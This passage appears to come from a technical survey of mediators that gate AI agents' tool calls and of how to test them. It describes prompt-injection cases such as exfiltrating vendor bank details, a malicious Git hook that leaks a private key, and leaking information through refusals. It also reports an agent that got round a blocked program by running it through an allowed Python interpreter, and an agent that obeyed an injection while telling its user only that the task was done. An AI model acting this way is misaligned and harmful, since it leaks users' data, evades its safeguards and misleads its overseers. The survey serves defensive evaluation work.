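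Sapien has to track how far the agent has got in the pattern and which results have been bound, and sometimes it has to track several possibilities at once. Suppose a task consists of forwarding an invoice from Acme and answering a question from Bob, and each part starts with a search of the inbox. The first search could belong to either part, so Sapien keeps both interpretations. When the agent forwards a message, Sapien discards any interpretation in which that message isn't the invoice. It refuses a call that fits none of the remaining interpretations.

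A language model writes the pattern from the user's request and the tools' documentation before the agent reads any outside material, so an injected instruction can't influence the pattern. If the user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, the model can't write the whole pattern in advance, so Sapien leaves a hole that the model fills once the agent has fetched the list. Anyone who can edit the list can then widen what the pattern allows, although they could add a harmful task to the list anyway.

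Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies assuming that an attacker already controls the agent completely. For each combination of a task and an attacker's goal, they checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that reached the goal. They replayed known attacks, had another model search for new ones, and decided the remaining cases by hand. Across AgentDojo's 949 combinations, Sapien's policies ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of the attacks, depending on the model that wrote them. Plain lists of permitted tools, also written for each task, ruled out 82.7% to 86.8%.

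The gap was wider on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with realistic applications, where the researchers chose attack goals that use the same tools as the task. Sapien's policies ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks, while the tool lists ruled out 32.4%. These figures don't count a model's own resistance to injection, so they aren't directly comparable with the attack rates in other studies.

More than four-fifths of the attacks that remained possible on each benchmark depended on meaning, mostly in content such as the body of a message or the text of a file. A pattern can specify exactly who receives a report while barely limiting what the report contains. Sapien can use a language model to check whether a summary is faithful, but the test assumed that an attacker could fool any such check. The researchers also disabled a tool that runs arbitrary Python code and restricted the terminal,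 because patterns over calls are of little use if one call can do anything.

Agents completed nearly as many tasks with Sapien as without it. They finished between one and five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, and their success rate on Toolathlon stayed within 4% of an unrestricted agent's. Writing the policy for a Toolathlon task took 148 seconds on average, and the average task took 679 seconds instead of 548.

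### Counts, confirmations and facts

Some policies depend on how often something has happened. The shop might let the agent send only one total to its accountant. Agenra gives each permission a quota and deducts each use from it before the tool runs. Every effect needs a permission from both the user's list and the application's list, and each list has its own counters.

Quotas make it hard to change a policy safely. Suppose the first permission on a list allows one deletion of file B, and the second allows one deletion of file A. An agent can delete A and then B. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, the agent can no longer do this. Agenra uses the first permission that fits, so deleting A uses up the widened permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover B. The change also lets the agent delete A twice.

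Choosing permissions more cleverly wouldn't always help. Suppose one permission lets the agent delete file A or B, and another lets it delete A or C. When the agent deletes A, the mediator has to use up one of the two permissions, and the agent may next try to delete the file that only that permission covered.

Agenra therefore checks whether a changed policy still allows every sequence that the old one allowed. The researchers proved the method correct in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and the mediator runs the same Lean code to make its decisions. The Python code around it, which translates policies and starts the tools, has not been proved correct. In a test with 51 changes the researchers wrote, the check approved all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the other 30. Preserving old sequences doesn't make a policy safe, however. For example, raising the quota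 for sending the report passed the check and let the agent send it a second time.

A mediator that remembers facts also needs a rule for which sources to accept them from. If the agent writes "Ana has approved this transfer", it may be repeating an injected instruction. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a mediator that accepts facts only from actual tool results and the user's messages. Each change to a booking or account uses up the user's confirmation, so the next change needs a new one.

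In NOMOS, a language model translates a company's written policy into rules beforehand. Unlike rules about single calls, rules about order can block the step they require. For example, one policy said that the agent must authenticate the user before any action, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the authentication tools, until the user was authenticated. Simple checks against the list of tools found and repaired this error. Such checks repaired or rejected 37% of the model's proposed rules for a simulated airline's policy and 13% for a simulated shop's.

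Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, with an open model of 26 billion parameters. In the airline tasks, 234 of the agent's 353 changes (66.3%) broke the written policy without NOMOS, compared with 3 of 116 (2.6%) with it. In the shop tasks, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. They counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules to avoid grading NOMOS by its own rules, but the separate set still covers only part of each policy. Many of the violations came from reading the policy strictly, so that every change needs its own confirmation. If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, the rates without NOMOS are 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the shop, and the improvement is smaller but still large.

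NOMOS cut the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks from 46.5% to zero. With the same model, Progent cut it to 5.6%, and most of its failures came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the recipient's account. NOMOS blocked those attacks with a rule that money may go only to accounts that the user has named or already paid. The rule also blocks payments to a legitimate new account that appears only in the bill. In some other AgentDojo suites, where the agent has to find most of its targets by reading, the share of harmless tasks completed fell by up to 76 percentage points. Yu and colleagues wrote the AgentDojo policies themselves because the benchmark has none.

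A gate that acts only when the agent tries to change something detects a skipped step late or not at all. In telephone support, for example, an agent may have to diagnose a fault and tell the customer what to do without changing any record. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tracks the agent's position in a written procedure and reminds it of the next step after each message from the user. On τ²-bench's telecom tasks, this raised the share of tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts from 19% to 61%, while a checker of individual changes reached only 20%. PolicyGuide guides the agent more than it restricts it, because it blocks an unauthorised change once but allows an immediate repeat.

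### What a refusal gives away

Suppose the shop has a separate file for each customer, and a hijacked agent requests `customers/ortiz.csv`. If the mediator responds with "protected" instead of "not found", the agent learns that Ortiz is a customer. The agent can pass this on in a later web request, even though the mediator returned no customer data and so has no value whose origin it could track.

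Chinaei calls this pattern *causality laundering*. ARM adds each refused call to its graph and links it to the next call, because the refusal may have influenced it. In one test, ARM refuses to let the agent read a system's password file, and the agent then tries to send an email that says the file exists. ARM blocks the email because of the link.

The evidence for ARM as a whole consists of three hand-built scenarios: this one, the laundered email, and the contact record with an untrusted address. ARM blocked all three in under a millisecond each, and the simpler check blocked none. Chinaei designed each scenario to require a feature that the simpler check lacks, so the result shows that the features work but is little evidence of how often they would matter.

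It also doesn't establish how many harmless calls ARM would stop. An agent that mistypes a file name, gets a refusal and tries again looks the same in the graph as one passing on a secret. Taken literally, the published algorithm refuses the call after a refusal and records that as another refusal, so it refuses the next call as well. Chinaei also describes the opposite weakness, that ARM can miss information passed on after a delay. None of the three scenarios continues past the blocked call, so they don't show how ARM behaves in a long session.

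Agents use the explanations that come with refusals, so withholding them would hurt their performance. Sapien identifies the argument that failed and shows the agent the code of the failed check. On Toolathlon, agents got past 84% of refusals within one retry. A mediator can reduce the information that refusals leak by giving the same answer for protected and missing files. It can still explain refusals that depend only on what the user asked for.

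### Holding an effect until more is known

All the mediators above have to decide when the agent makes a request, but sometimes the evidence they need arrives later. Hempel and colleagues give the example of an online guide that tells a coding agent to install a malicious Git hook, a script that Git runs whenever someone saves a change. Many projects use such hooks, so refusing them all would block ordinary work. Kairos can *defer* the decision. It writes the hook to a staging area that looks to the agent like the real project folder, and the agent continues working. When the agent saves a change, the hook runs and tries to send a private key to an outside server. Kairos blocks that request under its policy and discards the hook.

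Kairos first applies fixed rules, which can release an effect, refuse it or defer it. A judge, either a person or a language model, later decides on the deferred effects. It sees the user's task, the sequence of events so far and the origin of each value. It can't overrule a refusal by the rules. If the judge releases an effect, Kairos commits it by copying the staged files into the real folder or sending the waiting request.

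What Kairos can hold depends on the effect:

- It can stage changes to files, including deletions, because the agent can work with a copy.
- It can delay a request whose answer the agent doesn't need yet, such as posting a message. The agent gets a stand-in reply in the meantime.
- It can't delay a request that fetches information, because the agent needs the answer to continue. The judge has to decide before Kairos sends it.

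Nobody can take back a message, a payment or a disclosure once it is sent, so Kairos has to decide on each one beforehand. Waiting therefore doesn't help the shop's policy prevent the most obvious leak, a page request that carries customer data in its address, because Kairos has to decide on the request at once.

A discarded effect also remains in the model's context. After reading a stand-in reply, the agent may act as if it had posted a message. Kairos therefore lists the withheld effects for the agent and tells it that the rest of the task still stands and that it may repeat an effect only if the task requires it.

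Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on three benchmarks, including AgentDyn and AutoDojo. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks whose steps the agent has to discover. In AutoDojo, an attacker rewrites its instructions over six rounds to get past the defence.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded, without and with Kairos | Harmless tasks completed, without and with Kairos |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0%, 2.7% | 82.7%, 85.1% |
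| AgentDyn | 37.8%, 1.7% | 53.3%, 51.7% |
| AutoDojo | 52.4%, 8.8% | 66.7%, 65.3% |

On AgentDojo, a strict version that refused everything the rules couldn't approve stopped about as many attacks as the full system but completed only 42.7% of the harmless tasks. The rules therefore provide the security, while deferral and the judge together let the agent complete more harmless tasks. The experiment removed both at once, so it doesn't show how much each one helps.

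On AgentDyn, agents under attack completed 37.1% of their tasks with Kairos and 55.5% without it. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, but those that continued past two or more kept 62%, because later steps often needed the real result of an earlier one.

These benchmarks simulate their tools, so an adapter gave Kairos descriptions of tool calls, and Kairos did not have to interpret real file operations or network traffic. Hempel and colleagues also point out that no existing benchmark builds an attack out of individually legitimate steps. Although the table is good evidence about injected instructions in general, it is weak evidence about the kind of attack described at the start of this section.

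### Histories that the mediator cannot see whole

A hijacked agent can read `customers.csv` on Monday, save a summary in a notes file, and send the notes on Tuesday. If the mediator starts each session with `seen = 0`, it allows the actions on both days. Agenra's counters and Sapien's patterns last for only a single task. Kairos is designed to label each file the agent writes with the labels of everything the agent has read so far, which would carry the warning over to Tuesday. But the label on a sensitive file is attached to the file's location, so it is lost if the agent moves the file before reading it.

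One agent can also read the file and send the data in a message to another agent that has web access. Each mediator sees only one permitted operation unless the mediators share memory or label the message. Chinaei studied only a single agent. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that Sapien's patterns could cover several agents working at once, but they didn't test this.

Calls that run at the same time can cause problems even within one agent. If the mediator checked two requests to send the total before counting either against the quota, the quota could appear unused for both. Agenra avoids this by handling one call at a time, and its proofs hold only under that condition.

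The mediator can't check other parts of the history. An agent may copy customer data into a shared document on a hosted service. The policy allows this because the document belongs to the company, but if someone later makes the document public, the data leaves the company without further action by the agent. A hosted language model raises a more basic problem, since its provider receives the contents of `customers.csv` as soon as the agent reads the file. Kairos treats the connection to the provider as internal and assumes the provider doesn't work with the attacker. The shop has to decide whether its policy allows the same exception.

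Sometimes nobody on the agent's side knows whether an action succeeded, as when the agent sends the total to the accountant and the connection breaks before a reply arrives. Agenra still counts the attempt against the quota, so the accountant can't get the total twice but may not get it at all. Dyad, an open-source application builder whose quota rules Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues examined, instead restores the quota when a message fails. NOMOS requires a new confirmation from the user before the agent tries again.

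For the policy on customer data, the cautious choice is to set `seen = 1` as soon as the mediator permits the read, because a read that ends in an error may already have delivered part of the file. Holding requests adds another uncertain case, because a held message can fail when Kairos sends it, after the agent has already acted on a stand-in reply indicating success.

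## Testing a mediator

Suppose the owner of the web shop must choose between two mediators, and both developers report that theirs stops nearly all attacks. The owner can compare these figures only if both developers tested the same policy, used attacks that work, and counted results the same way. The owner also needs to know how much ordinary work each mediator blocks.

### Preparing the test

1. **Fix the policy.** The tester writes down the forbidden effects before running anything, then expresses the same policy in each mediator's own settings. Jieyu Li did this for eight coding agents, as closely as their settings allowed, and reported separately the cases in which an agent's documented defaults permitted an action. Otherwise a permissive setting looks like a defect.
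2. **Observe the true effects.** The tester runs each command without the mediator in an isolated container and records what changes. Judging the commands by reading them could repeat the misreadings that the test is supposed to find.
3. **Keep only attacks that work.** Li's six test suites started with 4,546 candidate attacks. When Bash ran them, 372 had no forbidden effect, so Li left those out.
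4. **Show that the mediator is switched on.** The test needs at least one forbidden operation that produces a logged refusal and one permitted operation that succeeds. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran such probes before every trial and also tried some ways around each restriction. If a required probe failed, they discarded the machine and started a new one. The permitted operations matter because a machine with a broken network connection would otherwise pass for one with a strict network policy.

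The tester then runs the same tasks and attacks with and without the mediator, and keeps the model and all other settings the same.

### What to count

Security, lost utility, fidelity of execution and delay need separate figures, because a mediator can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | What the tester counts | What the tester divides by |
|---|---|---|
| Over-allow rate | Forbidden operations that the mediator allows | All forbidden operations it judges |
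| Attack success rate | Attack trials in which the forbidden effect occurs | All trials of attacks that work without the mediator |
| False-positive rate | Permitted operations that the mediator refuses or escalates | All permitted operations it judges |
| Task-completion rate | Tasks whose result passes an independent check | All tasks attempted, including those the mediator stopped |
| Fidelity error rate | Allowed operations that give a different result with the mediator than without it | All allowed operations compared |
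| Added delay | Extra time with the mediator | Operations or tasks |

The over-allow rate measures the mediator alone, but the attack success rate also depends on the rest of the system. If the model ignores an injected instruction, or a sandbox stops the command, the attack fails even if the mediator would have allowed the action. A developer who switches to a more careful model can therefore report a lower attack success rate without improving the mediator.

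The two measures of utility can also diverge. AgentBouncer sometimes refused harmless operations, but agents solved about as many tasks with it as without it. Conversely, a mediator that rarely makes mistakes can still cause a task to fail if it makes one on a step the task requires.

To measure fidelity, Li compared each command's output, error messages and exit status with Bash's. Refusals should be counted separately because they reduce utility but don't mislead the agent with a wrong result.

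### Attacks that never reach the agent

A test can go wrong without producing an obviously wrong number. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited an existing benchmark of prompt injection, which the paper does not name. In a typical test of this kind, an agent has to check a list of vendors against a database, and the list contains a hidden instruction to email the vendors' bank details to an outsider. Shaw found four defects:

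- The test program inserted the attacker's instruction only if a text field matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it continued without reporting an error. Of the 43 attacks, 39 never reached the agent, but the program still counted them as trials.
- The program recorded a successful attack whenever the agent used a tool that the attacker wanted it to use, whatever the arguments. The vendor task itself needs a database query, so an agent that ignored the attacker and did its job could count as compromised.
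- All tasks shared a few emails and files and one database table, so some tasks referred to things that didn't exist. When such a task failed, the program blamed the defence for rejecting legitimate work.
- The program saved only percentages. Nobody could discover the other three defects from the results.

The first defect can make a useless defence look good. Only 4 of the 43 attacks were delivered, so even a mediator that allowed everything would have an attack success rate of at most 9.3%, provided that the program judged success correctly.

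It did not, and the second defect pushed the figures the other way. Shaw scored the same 258 recorded attack runs by both methods and found an attack success rate of 21.7% by tool name and 1.2% by arguments. The third defect raised the defence's supposed rejection rate for legitimate tasks from 6.7% to 10.3%.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had an attack success rate of 62.8% in the original benchmark. In Shaw's corrected test, none of the 43 attacks succeeded, although the model read the attacker's text in 41 of them. Shaw's test delivers different attacks and scores them differently, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the two defects. It also does not show that the model is safe against other attacks.

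Shaw's own harness gives each test a separate mailbox, set of files and database. Each test specifies where the attacker's text goes and which tool-call arguments count as a successful attack, such as the attacker's address as an email's recipient. Before a run, the harness rejects any test in which that location doesn't exist, the task never involves reading it, or the attacker's goal can't be achieved. During the run, it records every tool call with its arguments and result, and any decision by a defence, so others can recompute the rates without rerunning the agent.

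### Three defences on the corrected test

Shaw used the harness to compare three kinds of mediator. The first checks arguments against fixed rules, for example to reject database commands that destroy records. The second works out what the user wants and offers the agent only the tools that this requires. The third is a language model that compares each call with the user's request. These are the results with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra as the agent, converted from Shaw's percentages into counts:

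| Defence | Successful attacks, out of 43 | Ordinary tasks not completed, out of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 |
| Rules for arguments | 1 | 3 |
| Restricted tools | 0 | 3 |
| Language-model judge | 1 | 6 |

The results do not show which defence is best. Restricting the tools stopped one more attack than having no defence, and chance could easily account for that. Shaw calculates that a test would need 62 attacks per defence to have an 80% chance of detecting even a fall in the attack success rate from 60% to 35%.

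Shaw calls the last column's rate "false rejection", but the first row had no defence to reject anything, so its four failures must have another cause. A defence's effect is the number of failures it adds to those four, which is two for the judge. The measure of completion is also weak, because it requires only that the agent used every tool the task needs. An agent that wrote the wrong text to a file would pass. Shaw corrected this fault for attacks but kept it for ordinary tasks.

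In the one attack that succeeded without a defence, the agent carried out the attacker's instruction and told the user only that the ordinary task was done. A test based on the agent's own report would have missed the attack.

Another small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, failed all ten of Shaw's simplest tasks because it wrote ordinary text instead of valid tool calls. Any mediator tested with this model, even an ineffective one, would have an attack success rate of zero, so Shaw treats the model's security as unmeasurable.

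### Refusals from a reviewer that gave no answer

A mediator that uses a language model to review requests can stop attacks just by malfunctioning. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models review 80 requests that a policy permitted and 80 that it forbade. Their software carried out a request only after a clear approval. (The first author is Huihao Jing, not the Qishuai Jing whose mediators appeared in earlier sections.)

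Two versions used Qwen3.5-9B as the reviewer, with the same prompt. The prompt specified a fixed answer format, but only the second version forced the model's output into that format. Neither version let a forbidden request through, but the first carried out only 10 of the 80 permitted requests, while the second carried out 71. In the first version, the model correctly denied only 22 of the 80 forbidden requests. The other 58 were stopped because the software could not read the model's answer.

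Stopping the operation is the right response to an unreadable answer, but the tester should count these cases separately from denials because the developer can fix them by repairing the format, while correcting a wrong denial requires better judgement. Repairing the format also reveals the judgements that the unreadable answers had hidden. When the researchers repeated the test three times with some randomness in the model's output, the repaired version let through six, zero and three forbidden requests.

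### What three benchmarks measure

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* measures how a coding agent's built-in security settings affect attacks and ordinary work. *Permission Denied* measures the drawbacks of strict restrictions when nobody is attacking. *Same Operation, Different Permission* tests whether a reviewer can tell an authorized request from an unauthorized one.

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of setting on six coding agents, all running GLM-5.2. They wrote 23 coding tasks and added material that presents harmful steps as a normal part of the work. After each of 2,500 trials, separate checks examined the task and the harmful effects. The table gives six of the comparisons, with the setting off and then on.

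| Setting | Attack checks that succeeded | Task checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 29.2%, 95.6% | 77.1%, 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 57.1%, 0.8% | 90.9%, 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3%, 0.8% | 69.8%, 35.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1%, 50.0% | 99.2%, 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7%, 1.3% | 94.6%, 99.8% |
| Restriction to certain folders | 95.0%, 46.9% | 81.6%, 81.9% |

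Switching on automatic approval helps the attacker because it removes a protection, whereas the other settings add protection. Forbidding certain commands even improved the task results, partly because one attack had copied a secret signing key into a report that was supposed to contain no such material.

These percentages refer to individual checks, and a single trial can contain several, such as the five attack checks in one task. A rate of 50% could mean that every attack succeeded in half the trials or that half the attacks succeeded in every trial. The share of trials with at least one successful attack would be more useful to a user who wants no breaches.

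Averages across products can also be misleading. Restricting Codex CLI and gptme to certain folders reduced their attack rates from 100% and 90% to zero, while Claude Code's stayed at 97.5% and Qwen Code's fell by only 2.5 points. The average of 46.9% is far from the rate for any of the four. Each setting was also tested on its own tasks, so the table cannot show which setting protects best.

A tester needs both task checks and attack checks, as one trial with a list of allowed commands shows. Qwen Code refused to run an unauthorized program, but the agent then ran it through a Python interpreter that was on the list. The trial passed all six task checks, but all three attack checks showed that the attack had succeeded. In another trial, the agent finished the same task without the program.

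Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model and harness on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, first with no restrictions and then under a strict policy with a list of permitted network addresses, few writable folders and no administrator rights. They did not test attacks. Under the policy, every combination completed fewer tasks and cost more per task. The drop in completion rate ranged from 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5 to 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5. But Grok 4.5's cost per task rose by 167.3% and Claude Sonnet 5's by only 21.4%, so the completion rate alone would understate the policy's effect on Grok 4.5.

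Seven tasks required something that the policy forbade, so no agent could complete them. On the other 82 tasks, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. In a few cases, tasks failed because the benchmark's own check was wrong. One check accepted a tool only if it was in a folder that the policy had made read-only. Correcting this check raised success on the task under the strict policy from zero to 80.6%. Anyone measuring how much a mediator lowers success should look for such tasks and checks first.

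Jing and colleagues keep the operation fixed and change only the evidence that someone authorized it. For example, a refund may be legitimate while an employee has permission to issue it and forbidden after a manager withdraws that permission. Each of the benchmark's 50 scenarios has two legitimate versions and two forbidden ones, so a reviewer that always gives the same answer gets half of the versions wrong. The design also tests whether the description includes enough information, because a description that recorded only the refund would be identical in all four versions.

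Qwen3Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, allowed all 80 lawful requests in the test set and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. An unauthorized refund contains no harmful content, so a content filter is unlikely to stop it.

The researchers also used 1,215 requests from public examples for two access-control systems, with the systems' own software determining the correct answers. Qwen3.5-27B approved one forbidden request and denied ten permitted ones. Adding OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard as a second reviewer prevented the mistaken approval but blocked another 171 permitted requests. The benchmark tests each decision separately, so it doesn't show whether an agent could find another way to do the blocked work.

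### What zero failures prove

Li's mediator, ShellPlan, let none of 90 attacks succeed in trials with live agents. To find out how high the true rate could still be, suppose that each attack independently has the same probability *p* of succeeding. The Wilson interval contains every value of *p* that satisfies

*(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² p(1 − p) / n*

where *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of trials, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With no successes, *p̂* is zero. Dividing both sides by *p* and rearranging gives

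*p ≤ z² / (n + z²).*

For 90 trials, the upper bound is 3.84 / 93.84, or about 4.1%. For Shaw's 43 attacks, it is 8.2%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 380 attacks with no successes.

Li's trials were not fully independent, because ten models each attempted the same nine attack tasks once. If the outcome depended only on the task, there would be nine independent observations, and the bound would be about 30%. The models do differ, so the right bound lies between 4.1% and 30%. Adding new attack tasks would help, but testing more models on the same nine would not solve the problem.

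### Attackers who adapt

The Wilson bound applies to future attacks only if they and the tested attacks are effectively random draws from the same collection. But an attacker looks for the case most likely to succeed rather than choosing at random, and a fixed test estimates only the average success rate over its own cases.

Even an attacker who cannot find a better attack may be able to repeat the one they have. If each attempt independently succeeds 4.1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is *1 − 0.959²⁰*, or about 57%.

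In an adaptive test, the testers know how the defence works and revise their attacks after seeing how it responds. Shaw cites Zhan and colleagues, who in 2025 broke eight defences against prompt injection this way, with success rates above 50%. Shaw's attacks were fixed in advance, so Shaw does not claim that the defences would withstand an attacker who adapts. The low attack rate for lists of forbidden commands in *HarnessSecurity-Bench* has the same limitation. Chen and Lin found that most such lists fail to block another command with the same effect, and an attacker who knows the list can look for one.

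The result of an adaptive test depends on how hard the testers tried. A report should state what they knew about the mediator, whether they could see its verdicts, how many attempts they made and how the success rate grew with more attempts. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists and shows the developer what to repair. If all attempts fail, the test shows only that these testers found no weakness with the time and information they had.

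After a repair, the developer can keep the successful attacks as permanent tests, but the testers also need to attack the new version. The repaired mediator will pass the attacks that prompted the repair, and the repair may have opened a different gap.

### How many alarms are real

False positives add up over a working session. CARE, the mediator that scores commands, stopped 0.91% of safe commands in its main test. Over 200 harmless commands, that gives

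*200 × 0.0091 ≈ 1.8*

unnecessary interruptions. The figure is uncertain because it comes from just 3 wrong refusals among 329 safe commands. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.6%, or between 0.6 and 5.3 interruptions per 200 commands. The interruptions will also be unevenly distributed. If a project's usual build command triggers the alarm, its developers will see the alarm at every build.

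Liu and colleagues assumed that 1% of commands were dangerous when they estimated how many of CARE's refusals would be mistakes. If harmful commands are rarer, more of the alarms are false. As an invented example, suppose that a mediator detects 80% of harmful commands, wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones, and receives one harmful command in every 10,000. Out of a million commands:

- 100 are harmful, and the mediator stops 80 of them.
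- 999,900 are harmless, and the mediator stops 9,999 of them.

The share of real alarms is *80 / (80 + 9,999)*, or about 0.8%, which means about 125 false alarms for each real one. Even if the mediator caught all 100 harmful commands, the share would stay below 1%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.008%. This problem doesn't show up in a test set that is half attacks, where about 99% of the same mediator's alarms would be real.

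### The cost of asking a person

If the mediator in this example escalates these commands instead of refusing them, somebody has to read about 125 harmless descriptions for each harmful one, which takes about 42 minutes at 20 seconds per description. If people approve out of habit and refuse only half of the harmful commands they see, the combined system stops 40% of harmful commands, although the mediator detects 80%.

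*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) examines how software practitioners decide whether to approve an agent's requests. Some review requests carefully, while others approve them by default. In its survey, 69.2% of respondents said they were less likely to let an agent delete files, 61.7% said they would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never grant administrator rights. Some participants were also wary of requests that seemed unrelated to what they had asked for. Participants were describing what they would do, and they may be less careful when they are busy.

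The answers do indicate that an approval prompt for someone with these preferences should show whether the operation deletes anything, which data it reads, what rights it uses and how it relates to the task. If the prompt shows only a script's name, the reader has to work all this out or guess.

Standing rules can reduce the number of prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared them with approval of each action and with automated review. Participants set one rule for each category of consequence before a simulated day of work. A standing rule saves no effort if it is "ask", because the user still has to make the decision, so a test has to count how often that happens.

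Another option is to replace the person with a model. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Code's auto mode, in which a two-stage classifier reads the session's transcript and blocks tool calls it considers dangerous. The user no longer has to read the calls, but the classifier's errors need to be measured in the same way as any other mediator's.

Tests differ in what they assume about the person who answers permission prompts. In Li's trials with live agents, nobody was available to answer, so every escalated command failed. Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user who approves every proposed expansion of the policy. Zhu and colleagues had a language model answer the permission requests. The same mediator could look secure but obstructive when nobody answers, and convenient but unsafe when the user approves everything.

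A tester can run the mediator once with a user who refuses every escalated request and once with a user who approves every one. The first run shows how much work the mediator could block, and the second shows how much harm it prevents without the user's help. To find out where real users fall between these extremes, the tester has to give people actual descriptions of requests, including a few harmful ones, and record which requests they refuse and how long they take to decide.
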